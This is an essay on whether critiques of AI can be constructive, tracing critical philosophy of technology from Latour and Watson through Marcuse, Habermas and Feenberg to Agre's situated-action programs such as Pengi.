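# Can critique of AI be constructive? How critical philosophy of technology proposes alternative designs

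## What makes a critique of AI constructive

The critical philosophy of technology is the study of how social interests shape machines and how machines in turn shape social life. Its philosophers treat a factory, a road or a computer program as the result of choices that people could have made differently. Many of them, along with sociologists, lawyers, journalists and computer scientists, now write about artificial intelligence (AI), computer systems that do work otherwise requiring human judgement. They ask who owns these systems, whose data and labour go into them, and who is harmed by their errors. A common reply is that such critics only find fault and never propose anything better.

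Critics also make this charge against one another. In a Boston Review (2024) essay on AI and democracy, the writer Evgeny Morozov sorted most of them into two camps, which he calls realists and refuseniks. Realists hold that AI is here to stay and want to democratise it, through openness about models and training data, open-source rivals to the large companies, or public-sector services. Refuseniks trace AI to the military computing of the Cold War and consider it colonialist, racist and even eugenicist at root, so they see democratic control as cosmetic reform. Morozov objects that both camps "reify" AI by assuming that the AI that exists is the only kind possible, whether they accept it or denounce it. Few people in either camp work on what he calls AI's missing "Other", a different research agenda, political programme or set of technologies, though he sketches one himself. He grants that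 the division is rough, and he does not say who belongs to which camp, so it is hard to check how many critics it fits.

Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024), in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, contrast "sociotechnical dogmatism", the belief that better technology will cure society's imperfections, with "sociotechnical skepticism", which dwells on the unacceptable risks of AI. They call the sceptical outlook self-defeating. They argue that someone who blames AI for evils also found in most large organisations has no means of comparing policies or of improving an imperfect situation on incomplete information. However, they are describing ideal types and concede that few people hold the strong version. *Equity Bias* (2026), which proposes a framework for AI design, discusses Data Feminism, which studies how power shapes data, and Design Justice, which calls for democratic participation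 in design. It argues that both have exposed real problems but had little influence on AI development, because they lack concrete procedures that a team could follow inside an existing institution. This problem differs from the one Morozov identifies, since a critic may imagine another kind of AI vividly and still give engineers no practical steps to follow.

### Latour and Watson on repairing criticism

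Worries of this sort predate the present AI boom. In *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam*, the French sociologist Bruno Latour (2004), who had spent much of his career studying how scientists establish facts, asked whether scholars like himself had given the wrong people useful arguments. He quoted a Republican strategist who advised his party to keep stressing "the lack of scientific certainty" about global warming. Latour had also stressed scientific uncertainty, to free the public from claims that experts had presented as settled too early. Opponents of climate regulation were now doing the same to delay it. He also saw a resemblance between critique and conspiracy theories, which begin with disbelief and end by claiming to reveal powerful agents acting in secret.

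According to Latour, when people cherish an object, such as a god or a work of art, critics tell them that the object does nothing and that they are projecting their wishes onto it. When the same people claim to act freely, critics tell them that class, economics or genes determine what they do. Critics debunk the things they disbelieve and rely without question on the sciences they trust, and they are always right because they never apply both arguments to the same thing. Latour thinks this wins arguments but loses the audience, because nobody wants the things they care about treated this way.

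Latour instead recommends attention to "matters of concern". A matter of fact is something people regard as settled. A matter of concern is the same thing together with the people, institutions and disputes that keep it in existence. Most people took the space shuttle Columbia for granted as a machine until it broke up in 2003. Thousands of people then helped collect the debris for investigators, and it became clear how many things a flight depends on. The critic, Latour writes, is "not the one who debunks, but the one who assembles", someone who offers the participants a place to meet. He closes with Alan Turing's 1950 paper on thinking machines, which compared minds to atomic piles. In a small pile, the disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away, while in a large enough one it multiplies. Latour wants criticism to work like the large pile and produce more ideas than it receives. He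 describes an attitude more than a procedure, since he does not say who should bring the participants together or what happens if the technology's owner refuses to take part.

Sara Watson, a technology analyst, tried to turn the attitude into advice for journalists. In a 2016 report for the Tow Center, a research centre at Columbia Journalism School, she concluded that technology criticism lacked "a clearly articulated, constructive agenda". In the Tow Center's *Technology Criticism and Notions of Progress*, she attributed part of the problem to people associating technology with progress, which makes an objection to a technology sound like an objection to improvement. She also blamed the critics. In *Tech Criticism and Its Discontents*, she listed the traps they fall into, including "Deconstruction Without Alternatives", and gave Morozov as her example. He had made his name attacking "solutionism",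 the assumption that every problem has a solution and usually a technical one, and Watson remarked that this conveniently excused him from offering solutions. Eight years later he was criticising others for the same omission. His reversal does not refute him, but it suggests that the failing is as much a feature of technology criticism as of any one writer.

In two Tow Center reports, Watson argued that criticism can be constructive. *Salvaging Criticism* makes the case that it need not be pessimistic or oppositional, and that it can recast an issue or even offer a concrete alternative. In *Strategies for Constructive Technology Criticism*, she quoted Latour's description of the critic as one who assembles and asked critics to answer the question "What do we want instead?" They might answer with a policy recommendation, a design fix or just a thought experiment. She gave modest examples,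 such as asking Uber to show customers their passenger scores or pressing Facebook for privacy settings that illustrate their own effects. Readers who learn of such an option may demand it, and the company then has to consider it. Watson admits that finding the alternative is the hardest part, and that a writer who has one might do better to build it with venture capital than to describe it for pennies per word.

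Both of her examples leave the company's business model unchanged. Consumer pressure also has little effect when the people affected are not customers, as when a court or welfare office uses the software. Her writing has a wider aim, which the Harvard Gazette (2026) describes as turning technology from individual convenience toward the collective good.

### Critique, complaint and ethics

A critique examines a technology to bring out the assumptions, interests and power relations built into it, as well as its faults. In *What is Critique* (2001), the philosopher Judith Butler draws a similar idea from Michel Foucault, that the main task of critique is to "bring into relief the very framework of evaluation itself" rather than to decide whether a practice or an institution is good or bad. An alternative design is a system, method or institution that differs from the existing one in the respect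 the critic objected to. For example, a chatbot from a charity is an alternative for someone who objected to corporate ownership, but not for someone who objected to chatbots in classrooms.

A complaint may be entirely justified, but it is not yet constructive critique, because it alerts a designer to a problem without identifying the choice that caused it. Watson's examples of what she calls personal gripes include the novelist Jonathan Franzen on the distractions of Twitter and the writer Nicholas Carr on the stick shift he learned to drive with. She judges a grievance by whether it represents a larger concern. She also quotes the sociologist Karen Levy, who asks critics to state which quality of a specific tool troubles them, since people who are angry at a gadget are often really angry at bureaucracy or the concentration of wealth.

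Companies can fix a flaw in facial recognition without answering the deeper critique of it. *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, 2019) recounts that researchers found the software worse at recognising people of colour, and that companies such as Microsoft set out to fix this by improving its accuracy across skin tones. The technologist Nabil Hassein then asked whose interests a system that reliably identified Black people would serve. He questioned the assumption that accurate identification was desirable, given how the authorities had used surveillance against Black communities.

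Much AI ethics stays on Microsoft's side of that line. Greene and his colleagues examined what seven prominent statements of ethical principles had in common and what they left out. The statements dated from 2015 to 2018 and came from bodies that included OpenAI, the industry-backed Partnership on AI and the police-equipment maker Axon. They offered design and expert oversight as remedies, with little suggestion that anyone might limit AI or decline to build it. They also borrowed the vocabulary of critical scholars but mostly dropped those scholars' aim of social justice. This is an instance of co-optation, in which those criticised adopt a critical idea in a form that serves their original aims. Seven documents from the field's early years cannot represent all of AI ethics, but the pattern is a useful warning.

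In his *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* (2025), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff argues that researchers who look for biases in AI systems provide a free service to the industry, because they treat harms as bugs and the technology as given. That seems too sweeping, since a measured bias can also be grounds for withdrawing a system. His positive proposal is more helpful. He argues that ethics should begin with critique, by tracing how a technology came to look natural and who gained from it, but should also dare to judge and make political proposals for regulation.

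### Predictions of failure, and some technical terms

Nor is a critique a prediction that AI will not work. The difference is easier to see with a few technical terms in hand.

In rule-based AI, also known as symbolic AI, programmers write explicit rules and the computer applies them to symbols. The General Problem Solver, which Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw created in 1957, looked for steps that would lead from a given situation to a stated goal. It did best when the goal was clear and the rules of the problem stayed fixed. In machine learning, programmers instead write a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs fit a body of examples or score well on some measure of success. A spam filter, for example, can learn from messages that people have marked as junk. A language model is a machine-learning system that developers train on enormous quantities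 of text to predict what comes next, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT composes its answers by repeating that prediction. An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a language model, that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web or running code, and uses the result of each action to choose the next.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that everyday skill rests on tacit cultural knowledge which no one can spell out as rules. Morozov points out that Dreyfus did not question the assumption that intelligence consists in solving problems and reaching goals. The argument about rules loses much of its force against machines that do not depend on hand-written rules. Morozov judged in 2024 that generative AI had put the position of "AI futilitarians", who enjoyed explaining why AI would never succeed, in crisis, and progress since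 then has made that position even harder to defend. An objection to what the machines are for, however, does not depend on their failing, and may well become more pressing as they improve.

The vocabulary also helps a critic find the disputed choice. In a rule-based system, that choice may be in a rule that anyone can read. In a learned system, it is in the training examples and in what the developers counted as success. An agent also involves choices about which accounts and tools it may use and when it must ask a person.

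### Four questions for every case

Whether a critique proved constructive depends on what people did with it, which four questions help to establish. Did the critique lead to a specification of what the alternative must do, definite enough for someone else to build from? Did anyone build the alternative? Did people use it outside research, where budgets, habits and superiors get in the way? And did it reduce the problem that the critique had named? An alternative can meet the first three tests and fail the fourth, which is the hardest to assess because it requires comparing the problem with how it was before, or with how it would have been without the alternative.

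Social media is a familiar example. Critics have long objected that platforms such as Twitter make money by selling attention, arrange posts to hold it, and decide privately what users may say. Ben Tarnoff's *The technologies of all dead generations* describes Mastodon, a network of social media servers that Eugen Rochko designed around different values. Its design is clearly specified, with no advertising, posts in reverse chronological order, and moderation by each server, which may also cut off contact with others. Rochko built it with crowdfunding, and volunteers run most of the servers. The public uses it, and it drew more attention after Elon Musk took over Twitter. When the far-right network Gab set up a Mastodon server, most of the others blocked it, so this way of moderating has worked in at least one difficult case.

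Tarnoff is unsure about the fourth question. Mastodon kept followers, reposts and likes from Twitter, and he wonders whether these features work against the values Rochko wanted to serve. He doubts that anyone can settle this in the abstract. The answer also depends on which problem the critic had named. People who moved to Mastodon no longer see advertisements or a feed ranked for engagement. If the critic objected to a few companies' power over public debate, their move may have changed little.

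Some critics reject the demand for alternatives altogether. Butler considers the question of what use it is to think differently if we don't know beforehand that a better world will follow, and replies that the question itself may be at fault. Tarnoff wants people to build new systems, but worries that the relief of finally making something will tempt them to stop criticising too soon.

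## Why technology could be designed differently: Marcuse, Habermas and Feenberg

Asking a critic for an alternative assumes that engineers could have built something else. If technology can develop in only one way, a critic can ask people to slow down or use less of it, but cannot offer another design. In the 1960s, the question of whether technology could be different divided the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists who drew on Marx. Herbert Marcuse thought that a different society could have a different science and technology. Jürgen Habermas, a generation younger, replied that technology has one basic logic, which people can confine but not replace. Andrew Feenberg, who had studied with Marcuse, later combined ideas from both and applied them to actual machines and institutions.

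### A new science, or limits on the existing one

In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse (1964) noted that physicists since Galileo have explained things by measurable quantities and left out purposes, so a scientific description of a river or a worker contains nothing about what would be good for either. He accepted that this makes science neutral in the sense that its results can serve any goal, just as a computer works equally well for a capitalist or a socialist administration. But he thought this neutrality had a social meaning. Nature without purposes of its own looks like raw material for control, and a society that counts workers as interchangeable units of labour time treats people in much the same way. He concluded that the concepts and methods of science already link the control of nature to the control of people, before anyone applies them. He therefore expected scientists in a pacified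 world to reach "essentially different concepts of nature" and establish different facts.

Marcuse's new science is hard to picture, because he named no fact it would establish and gave no description an engineer could start work from. He denied that he wanted to bring back an older physics of purposes, and he called scientific method the only one that can now claim objective validity. In *Marcuse or Habermas*, Feenberg (1996) traces Marcuse's idea to avant-garde art, especially surrealism, which Marcuse took as a model for a technology that would develop nature's own potential. Feenberg compares Frank Lloyd Wright, who tried to fit his buildings into their surroundings, with Mies van der Rohe, whose buildings display technical power.

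Habermas replied to Marcuse in 1968. *Technology and Science as »Ideology«* aims to bring technical control back under the agreement of people who act and negotiate together, but not to replace technology with another kind. As Feenberg reconstructs the argument, technology belongs to purposive action, in which people choose means to reach a goal and judge them by their success. Habermas followed the anthropologist Arnold Gehlen, who saw technical development as a series of devices that supplement the human body and mind. Every society needs such devices, so technology is a project of the whole species and not of one class or period. Marcuse had written of nature as another subject, and Habermas objected that this extends a relationship between people to a domain where only instrumental relations are possible. *Technology and Nature*, a defence and critique of Marcuse, also presents the objection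 that if technology is a generic human enterprise, the idea of a "new" technology may be incoherent.

Habermas was not defending rule by experts. In a note to a later essay, he asked readers to take his remarks on the ideology of science and technology as a reply to West German apologists for technical progress, including Gehlen. He wanted to limit technical reasoning to production and administration, because he thought it does damage when it takes over matters that people should settle by talking. In *The Theory of Communicative Action*, he described how money and administrative power displace discussion in everyday life, which he called the colonisation of the lifeworld. (The Habermas Machine, an AI system, takes its name from his account of discussion.) Feenberg noticed that the index of this long book does not contain the word "technology".

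Agger (1976), in *Marcuse & Habermas on New Science*, judged that Marcuse was closer to Marx and that Habermas's position led only to political reformism. A designer might accept reformism, but the greater difficulty is that Habermas's theory can help someone argue for keeping a program out of the classroom but doesn't explain how to build a better program.

Feenberg answers Habermas with an argument from Marcuse's essay on the sociologist Max Weber. Efficiency is the ratio of outputs to inputs in every society, but someone has to decide what counts as an input, an output, a hazard or waste before anyone can calculate it. If injured workers bear the cost of their injuries and the firm does not, a dangerous machine may be counted as the efficient one. Habermas had once argued that science cannot choose between technologies that do the same job, and even in the 1968 essay he wrote that social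 interests determine the "direction, functions, and pace of technical progress". Marcuse and Habermas therefore both accepted that interests influence designs, but they disagreed about whether this changes what technology fundamentally is.

Feenberg more or less leaves that disagreement open, and a designer can too. He sees no need for a new science, because reformers can apply existing technical principles differently, as environmentalists have done. He also keeps Habermas's limits on where technology belongs. In the 1930s and 1940s, for example, doctors promoted infant formula in the mistaken belief that it was healthier than breast milk, and its spread to countries without clean water caused infant diarrhoea. The sensible objection was to the use of the product, however well its makers designed it. Feenberg wants critics to be able to ask whether a technology belongs in some part of life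 and, where it does, whose values its design serves.

### Heidegger and Ellul

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who had taught Marcuse, and the French writer Jacques Ellul leave designers much less to do. Feenberg writes in *Democratic Rationalization* that both believed modern people have become objects of the technical order they created. Heidegger called this condition "enframing", in which everything appears as a resource to store and use. In a 1949 lecture he called mechanised agriculture "in essence the same" as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. Feenberg objects that a theory this abstract cannot distinguish electricity from atom bombs, so it provides no basis for deciding which technology to change, only for adopting a different attitude towards the same machines.

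Thomson (2000), in *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology*, considers this unfair to Heidegger. By the "essence" of technology Heidegger meant the way things show up for people in a particular age, which changes from one age to another. He also recommended *Gelassenheit*, or letting-be, which means using devices while remaining free to put them down. Thomson's example is the Amish, some of whom leave their mobile phones in the outhouse overnight so that calls do not interrupt life together. They may also live with a new device for years before deciding whether it strengthens the community. This is a usable criterion, although Thomson admits that pacemakers and hearing aids show it needs refinement. He also quotes Heidegger's statement that no group of statesmen, scientists or technicians can "brake or direct the progress of history in the atomic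 age". Heidegger gives users more guidance than Feenberg allows, but he offers engineers little.

### Several workable designs

Feenberg's own case begins with underdetermination, the claim that technical criteria leave several workable designs open, so social choices determine which one people build. In *Alternative Modernity*, Feenberg traces the idea to the philosophy of science, where the Duhem-Quine principle holds that scientists never have logically compelling reasons to prefer one theory to its competitors. Similarly, there is often no decisive technical reason to choose one machine over others that also work. The definition of the problem may also change as people try to solve it.

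Feenberg takes his example, the early bicycle, from the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. Sportsmen wanted speed, which at the time required a high front wheel that made the machine unstable. Other riders wanted transport, and wheels of equal size gave them a safer but duller ride. The two designs shared the market for years, and neither was a stage in the development of the other. The high-wheeler came to look like a clumsy ancestor of the "safety" model after the safety won and received all the later improvements.

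The bicycle example shows that people had a choice of designs, but they may still have chosen well. A determinist could add that technical merit decided the matter in the end, because air-filled tyres soon made the safety bicycle fast as well. Having many possible designs also doesn't guarantee a better one, since they may all share the fault the critic objects to. To get from underdetermination to a proposal, the critic has to find a particular design that works and give evidence that it does better on the point in dispute.

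The debate on the British Factory Bill of 1844 is stronger evidence for Feenberg, because the opponents of a shorter working day said outright that there was no other option. Lord Ashley and his allies wanted to limit the work of women and children. Factory owners had machines made for small workers and regarded child labour as a requirement of the machinery. They said it would be inefficient to give adults work that children did as well or better. Sir James Graham, the Home Secretary, had introduced the bill but sided with the owners against Ashley's demand for shorter hours. He warned that a shorter day would conflict with the depreciation cycle of the machines, lower wages and prove "fatal" against foreign competition. The reformers eventually succeeded, and the predicted disaster did not happen. Factory work became more intensive. In this case prohibition led to redesign, because children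 became pupils and later started work with more skill and discipline, which the designers of machines came to take for granted.

Graham's forecast is worth remembering when a company describes one of its practices as technically unavoidable. However, the more intensive labour suggests that the remaining workers bore part of the burden of the reform by working harder. Ashley's motives were also hardly democratic, since he was outraged that factory women were forming clubs, drinking and smoking like men.

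Feenberg also chose a reform that worked, but his *Alternative Modernity* describes a case that ended differently. The nuclear industry had committed itself to unsafe designs in the 1960s and could not adapt when the public demanded higher standards in later decades. Some owners converted their plants to fossil fuels, which had serious faults of their own. Public pressure halted the technology without producing a better version of it.

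### How a choice comes to look technical

Feenberg uses the term "technical code" to explain why designs so often look inevitable even though designers had options. A technical code is a social interest or value that has become a standard design rule and now looks purely technical. For example, tools and workplaces fit adult hands and heights because society removed children from the workforce, though hardly anyone thinks of a workbench's height as the result of a political struggle.

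Feenberg's fullest illustration in *Democratic Rationalization* is the American steamboat. Boilers often burst when they were old or crews pushed them too hard. After several deadly accidents in 1816, Philadelphia consulted experts on safer designs, and in 1837 the Franklin Institute gave Congress detailed recommendations. Shipowners objected to the cost and pointed out that passengers kept buying tickets. Congress did not pass effective laws until 1852, by which time accidents had killed 5,000 people. Once the law required thicker walls and safety valves, the accident rate fell dramatically. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers eventually issued uniform codes, and engineers stopped treating safety valves as extras that owners could omit to save money.

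The delay between the 1837 report and the 1852 law is the most telling part of the story. Experts had already said how to build a safer boiler, but lawmakers had not yet decided that safety mattered more than the owners' costs. The case also explains why an alternative usually looks expensive at first. People compare it with a design that engineers have refined for decades, and their cost calculations leave out the harm the critic objects to.

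Feenberg goes further and says that better designs can usually be found once a new rule is in force, so one can often ignore arguments about cost until then. This advice is risky because, if every measure of efficiency belongs to some technical code, the supporter of a bad design can always promise that it will look efficient under a future code. The boiler reformers had a measure that did not depend on which code one preferred, because anyone could count the deaths before and after. Critics of other technologies need a similarly independent measure.

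### Managers, markets and convergence

Feenberg's next premise is that managers tend to choose technology that preserves their freedom to make decisions without those affected, which he calls "operational autonomy". According to *Critical Constructivism*, shareholders and directors of a capitalist firm mostly leave managers alone while the firm meets its financial targets, and the managers owe workers and neighbours only what the law requires. His standard example is the assembly line, which divides skilled work into simple tasks and sets the pace, so managers can get a steady output from people who have no stake in the firm's success. Managers need not be greedy or malicious to make such choices, because competition and an unmotivated workforce would push anyone in the job the same way. Feenberg thinks they steer progress in directions compatible with their position rather than hold it back.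 He sees the same pattern on the internet, where a few corporations that control the main platforms developed one technique after another for harvesting personal data.

In *Democratic Rationalization* he adds that an economy of workers' cooperatives would not regard the assembly line as an advance. This is a conjecture, and he describes no cooperative that designed its machinery differently. A cooperative that sold its goods in the same market as other firms might well install an assembly line too.

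This doubt reflects a more general objection that industrial societies converge. The Soviet Union abolished private ownership of factories, yet managers ran its factories much as they did in the West. If two hostile systems arrived at the same technology and hierarchy, perhaps the technology requires the hierarchy.

Feenberg accepts that the two systems converged and that their engineers mostly had rational grounds for what they did. But he argues that the Soviet Union never developed a technology of its own. It adopted machines and management methods that capitalist owners in the West had already shaped to cheapen, pace and control labour, and it imported that form of control with them. In his view, the similarity has a historical cause and was not required by technology as such.

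The reply shows that convergence is compatible with choice, but not that workers could have run an advanced industry successfully. Soviet planners had decades to develop other methods, but they also wanted control from above, so we cannot tell from their case whether the machines required authority or the planners chose machines that suited it. Separating the two explanations would require a large industrial economy controlled by its workers, and neither Feenberg nor his opponents can point to one.

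Large language models raise the same puzzle, because leading companies in the United States and China build them in much the same way. They train a very large model to predict text, then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers and tasks whose results a computer can check. Feenberg's explanation of Soviet industry partly applies here, since researchers publish their methods, change employers and copy one another's models. Competition matters too, because a company that tries something very different may spend a fortune on a model that its customers find worse.

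Feenberg could agree, since he sees market pressure as a social cause and not a law of engineering. But for a company that has to survive in the market, that pressure can be as binding as a law of engineering. The recipe still leaves open which texts the developers use and on what terms, whose ratings count, what the company records about its users, and who can change the rules. Competition may narrow these choices too, since a developer that pays writers for their texts has higher costs than one that does not. How much it narrows them is an empirical question, and a developer with similar computing power but different owners would be a better test than another company.

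### Users and patients who changed a system

Max Weber used "rationalization" for the growth of calculation and control in social life, which he expected to end in an "iron cage" of bureaucracy. Feenberg chose the phrase "democratic rationalization" to be provocative. He uses it for changes won by the people a technology affects, which spread control over the technology more widely while keeping it workable.

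Feenberg also describes how public complaints become technical requirements. The public almost always intervenes after a technology is in use, when people have experienced its harms or found something missing. They complain in a mixture of ordinary and technical language. Because words such as "health" and "security" are meaningful to both the public and experts, experts can turn the complaints into requirements. In Flint, Michigan, residents noticed the colour and smell of their tap water, and a scientist who helped them tested it and found lead. Engineers could act once the problem had been identified and measured. A chemist may see lead as an element with a certain atomic weight, but the residents saw it as a threat to their children's brains and a sign of racial discrimination.

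Feenberg's two favourite cases are less tidy. In the 1980s the French telephone company gave away millions of small terminals, called Minitels, so that subscribers could consult databases. It feared that people would reject anything that looked like office equipment, so it made the terminal look like a telephone accessory. Some users concluded that they should be able to talk to each other on it. Soon many were using it mainly for anonymous chat, in search of company, amusement and sex. In Feenberg's words, they "hacked" a network its planners had meant for the central distribution of information.

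The other case concerns AIDS patients who wanted experimental drugs. The rules of medical research protected people from exploitation, but the same concern kept many dying patients out of trials they were eager to join. Patients could fight this collectively because gay men had already organised to campaign for their rights. According to Feenberg, the challenge changed the system, and by the mid-1990s both the US Food and Drug Administration's regulations and the design of experiments were in flux.

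*Is Critical Constructivism Critical Enough?*, a chapter otherwise sympathetic to Feenberg, disputes his reading of the Minitel. When users began to chat, the telephone company adapted and made money from it. The company also profited from the paid services that other firms offered on the network, including the *messageries roses*, or "pink messages", on which operators posed as receptive women. The chapter calls this absorption and compares it with Facebook's decision in 2014 to offer some fifty gender options, which answered its critics and also gave it more data about its users. The objection is convincing if democratic rationalization has to give more people control, because French users changed what the network was for but gained no lasting say in how the company ran it.

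The AIDS patients did better by that standard, since they helped change the rules for later patients. Their victory also shows why experts remain necessary. Researchers have to establish whether a drug works, which may be difficult if everyone can get it without joining a trial. A good redesign had to serve both the patients who needed treatment at once and those who would need a proven treatment later.

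Feenberg concedes that public intervention can also go badly wrong, and gives the anti-vaccination movement as an example. He replies that a challenge to experts must uncover real problems that the experts can solve. This standard is reasonable, but people often cannot apply it until the experts have investigated, and somebody has to decide which complaints deserve an investigation.

### Whether a better design ends the conflict

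Feenberg expects good redesign to settle many disputes. Following the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, he calls an innovation "concretizing" when it meets several demands with one design. The electric car, for example, satisfies environmentalists as well as commuters. Protest may be necessary to get the experts to listen, but the protesters want a new design, not the defeat of an opponent.

The example works only for the environmentalists who objected to exhaust fumes, and who have most of what they wanted. Those who wanted fewer cars and more trains have lost ground to a cleaner car. *Is Critical Constructivism Critical Enough?* makes a similar objection in general terms. It argues that Feenberg rejects Habermas in theory but relies on him in practice, because Feenberg's remedies depend on reasonable dialogue between groups who treat each other as equals. Drawing on the sociologist Pierre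 Bourdieu, the chapter replies that the force of an argument depends partly on the status of the person who makes it. Powerful groups have usually written the rules of debate as well, and newcomers may have to give up their original complaint to sound reasonable.

The chapter recommends the political theorist Chantal Mouffe's "agonism", in which opponents accept each other as legitimate but do not expect to agree. It borrows the example of Greenpeace and the oil company Shell from Popa, Blok and Wesselink. On the agonistic view, the two should keep seeking conflict and responding to each other's demands, and a final settlement would be bad for both. Applied to AI, agonism casts doubt on the search for shared ethical principles and on many efforts to include marginalised people in development, since companies may hear them out with no definite result, or absorb their criticism into a project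 whose purpose nobody has questioned. An agonistic policy would open that purpose to dispute.

This describes the risk of co-optation better than Feenberg does, but it offers designers less guidance. Engineers eventually have to build one system or another, and some people will dislike it. *Is Critical Constructivism Critical Enough?* raises this difficulty itself, and also acknowledges that a large company can outlast a small group of opponents. Thomson similarly doubts Feenberg's hope that AIDS patients, environmentalists, Minitel users and others will one day form a common movement, because egalitarian groups have tended to split when they try to build large alliances. As safeguards, the agonistic chapter suggests giving all contenders equal resources and running innovation in repeated cycles, so that the losers of one round can contest the next. It does not specify who would fund the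 contenders or enforce the repeated cycles.

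## From philosophical criticism to a different AI program

Most of Feenberg's reformers were outsiders who had to persuade or compel engineers to change a technology. In the 1980s, a handful of AI researchers tried to change their own field. They started from a philosophical objection to how AI explained human action, especially its assumption that people act by carrying out plans, and wrote programs that did not rely on that assumption.

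### Action as the execution of a plan

AI researchers took this idea largely from *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), by the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. Behaviourists had explained behaviour as a series of responses to stimuli, and the three psychologists wanted to explain why it is so well organised. They proposed that people follow Plans, which they considered essentially the same as computer programs. A morning's Plan might consist of dressing, eating breakfast and answering letters, each of which divides into smaller activities, down to simple movements.

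A planning program works in much the same way. It starts with a "world model", a set of symbols that describe the objects around it. It then searches for a sequence of actions that would turn the present situation into the desired one, usually by simulating the effect of each action on the model. A much simpler part of the program then carries out the steps in order.

Hubert Dreyfus had been attacking AI since his 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. His argument about tacit knowledge also applies to plans. A plan for making breakfast leaves out most of what a cook takes for granted, and a programmer who adds rules to cover the omissions needs more rules for when to apply them. Following Heidegger, Dreyfus thought that skilled people mostly respond directly to familiar surroundings, without consulting a mental description of them.

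Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, reached a similar conclusion by studying videotapes of people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) describes how the system interpreted what people did as steps in a plan its designers had written in advance, so it gave the wrong help when someone misunderstood an instruction and did something else. Suchman accepted that people plan, but argued that a plan does not produce their actions as a program produces a computer's output. A canoeist may look at the rapids and decide to keep left, but once in the water she responds to the current, and the plan is one of several things she can draw on.

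Suchman's version was more useful to designers. Dreyfus had explained why a certain kind of program would fail, but Suchman described how people manage without a complete plan, which a programmer could try to imitate.

### Agre's method

Philip Agre, who completed his doctorate at the AI laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1988, tried to turn philosophical criticism of AI into a different AI program. Agre (1997) recalled that he had struggled to find an original thesis topic because every subject seemed to lead back to a few technical solutions that others had already explored. He came to blame the field's vocabulary. AI researchers used "planning" narrowly for a particular family of algorithms and broadly for any orderly behaviour. When a critic rejected the algorithms, researchers thought he was denying that behaviour had any order, which sounded absurd to them.

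In *Computation and Human Experience*, Agre used the term "critical technical practice" for technical work that includes critical reflection on itself. Philosophers such as Heidegger had long argued that people are involved in their surroundings rather than isolated minds looking out at them, and Agre wanted to "argue it technologically".

Agre began by collecting examples of planning from his own life, filling a notebook with detailed accounts of washing the dishes or taking out the rubbish. AI researchers had often drawn on introspection, but they tried to observe their thoughts, while Agre wrote down what he had done and what had happened.

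With a fellow student, David Chapman, he then named recurring patterns. The names worked best when they were more general than the episode and more concrete than a technical term. A "hassle", for example, was a small problem that kept coming up in a routine, such as cutlery sliding towards the waste disposal unit in the sink. Once he had described one hassle fully, he began to notice similar ones elsewhere, and writing those down raised unexpected questions. He kept this up for a couple of years. The notebooks record only one graduate student's habits, so they cannot establish how people in general act. Agre used them as a source of ideas and accepted that an engineering proposal has to be shown to work.

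Agre then traced a technical difficulty to a metaphor. Planning programs ran into trouble outside very simple test worlds because they had to keep the world model accurate and search through an enormous number of possible sequences of actions. In *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) asked why the search was taking place inside the machine, rather than looking for a faster way to search, as an engineer normally would. He noticed that many of AI's technical terms had once referred to things people do or use in the world. A person searches a messy workbench for the tin-snips, or writes a shopping list on the back of a bank statement. In AI, searches and lists had become processes and structures in a computer's memory. Agre called the metaphor behind this change "mentalism". It separates the mind inside from the world outside, and it encourages researchers to solve every problem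 by putting a copy of the world in the head.

Agre then replaced the metaphor of inside and outside with metaphors of interaction, such as conversation and participation, a preference he called "interactionism". He assumed that everyday life is almost entirely routine, that people improvise all the time, and that their surroundings mostly help them, whereas planners had treated life as a series of problems to solve and surprises as exceptions. Deliberate planning became the special case in his account, which he called the "situated activity" view.

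Reading helped Agre put it into words. He sought out Dreyfus and Suchman, who directed him to Heidegger and to Harold Garfinkel, a sociologist who studied how people make sense of ordinary situations. For a long time Agre could not understand their books, because he read every sentence as the specification of a mechanism. He made progress only when he stopped translating the books into mechanisms and learned their language on its own terms. But then he could not explain his new ideas to his colleagues, who were still translating ideas into mechanisms. They told him to write a program that solved problems better than anyone else's, a demand he later rejected.

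Agre and Chapman did write programs, though. Agre's rule was to study the regularities in how a creature deals with its surroundings, then choose the simplest machinery that could take advantage of them. He first wrote a program that moved toy blocks and reasoned afresh at every moment about what to do. It stored the reasons for its earlier decisions, so it had to work out only what had changed.

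### How Pengi played without a plan

The better-known program, which Chapman wrote, played the video game Pengo. Agre and Chapman (1987) presented it in *Pengi* as a demonstration that very simple machinery can produce activity that looks planned. In the game, the player controls a penguin chased by bees among ice cubes. A bee can kill the penguin by stinging it or kicking an ice cube into it, while the penguin can kill a bee only by kicking an ice cube at it. The bees change direction partly at random, so a plan to go round a particular cube and kick it at a particular bee usually fails because the bee flies off, another one comes near, or the cube gets knocked away.

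A planning program would give every object a name, such as BEE-34 or ICE-CUBE-61, and track its location. Pengi instead represented objects by their current role for the player, with descriptions such as *the-bee-I-am-attacking*. Agre called this "deictic representation", after the linguists' term for words like "here" and "this", which refer to different things depending on who uses them and where. If Pengi attacked one bee and then another, the same description applied to each in turn and led to the same response, so the program never had to identify the individual bee.

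Other descriptions covered facts that mattered for the next move. If a bee was on the far side of a neighbouring ice cube and closer to it than the penguin was, the bee might get there first and kick it. In that case Pengi moved the penguin out of the way, unless the bee was heading in the other direction.

Pengi's best trick was to attack a bee with two kicks when no ice cube was in line with it. The program could kick one cube so that it slid into another and stopped in a useful position, then move the penguin behind the first cube and kick it at the bee. Pengi made the second kick because a cube was now in line with a bee and the path between them was clear, whereas a planner would have made it because it was the next step in the plan. Pengi would have kicked the cube even if it had got there by accident. If a better opportunity arose after the first kick, Pengi took it and perhaps returned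 to the original bee later.

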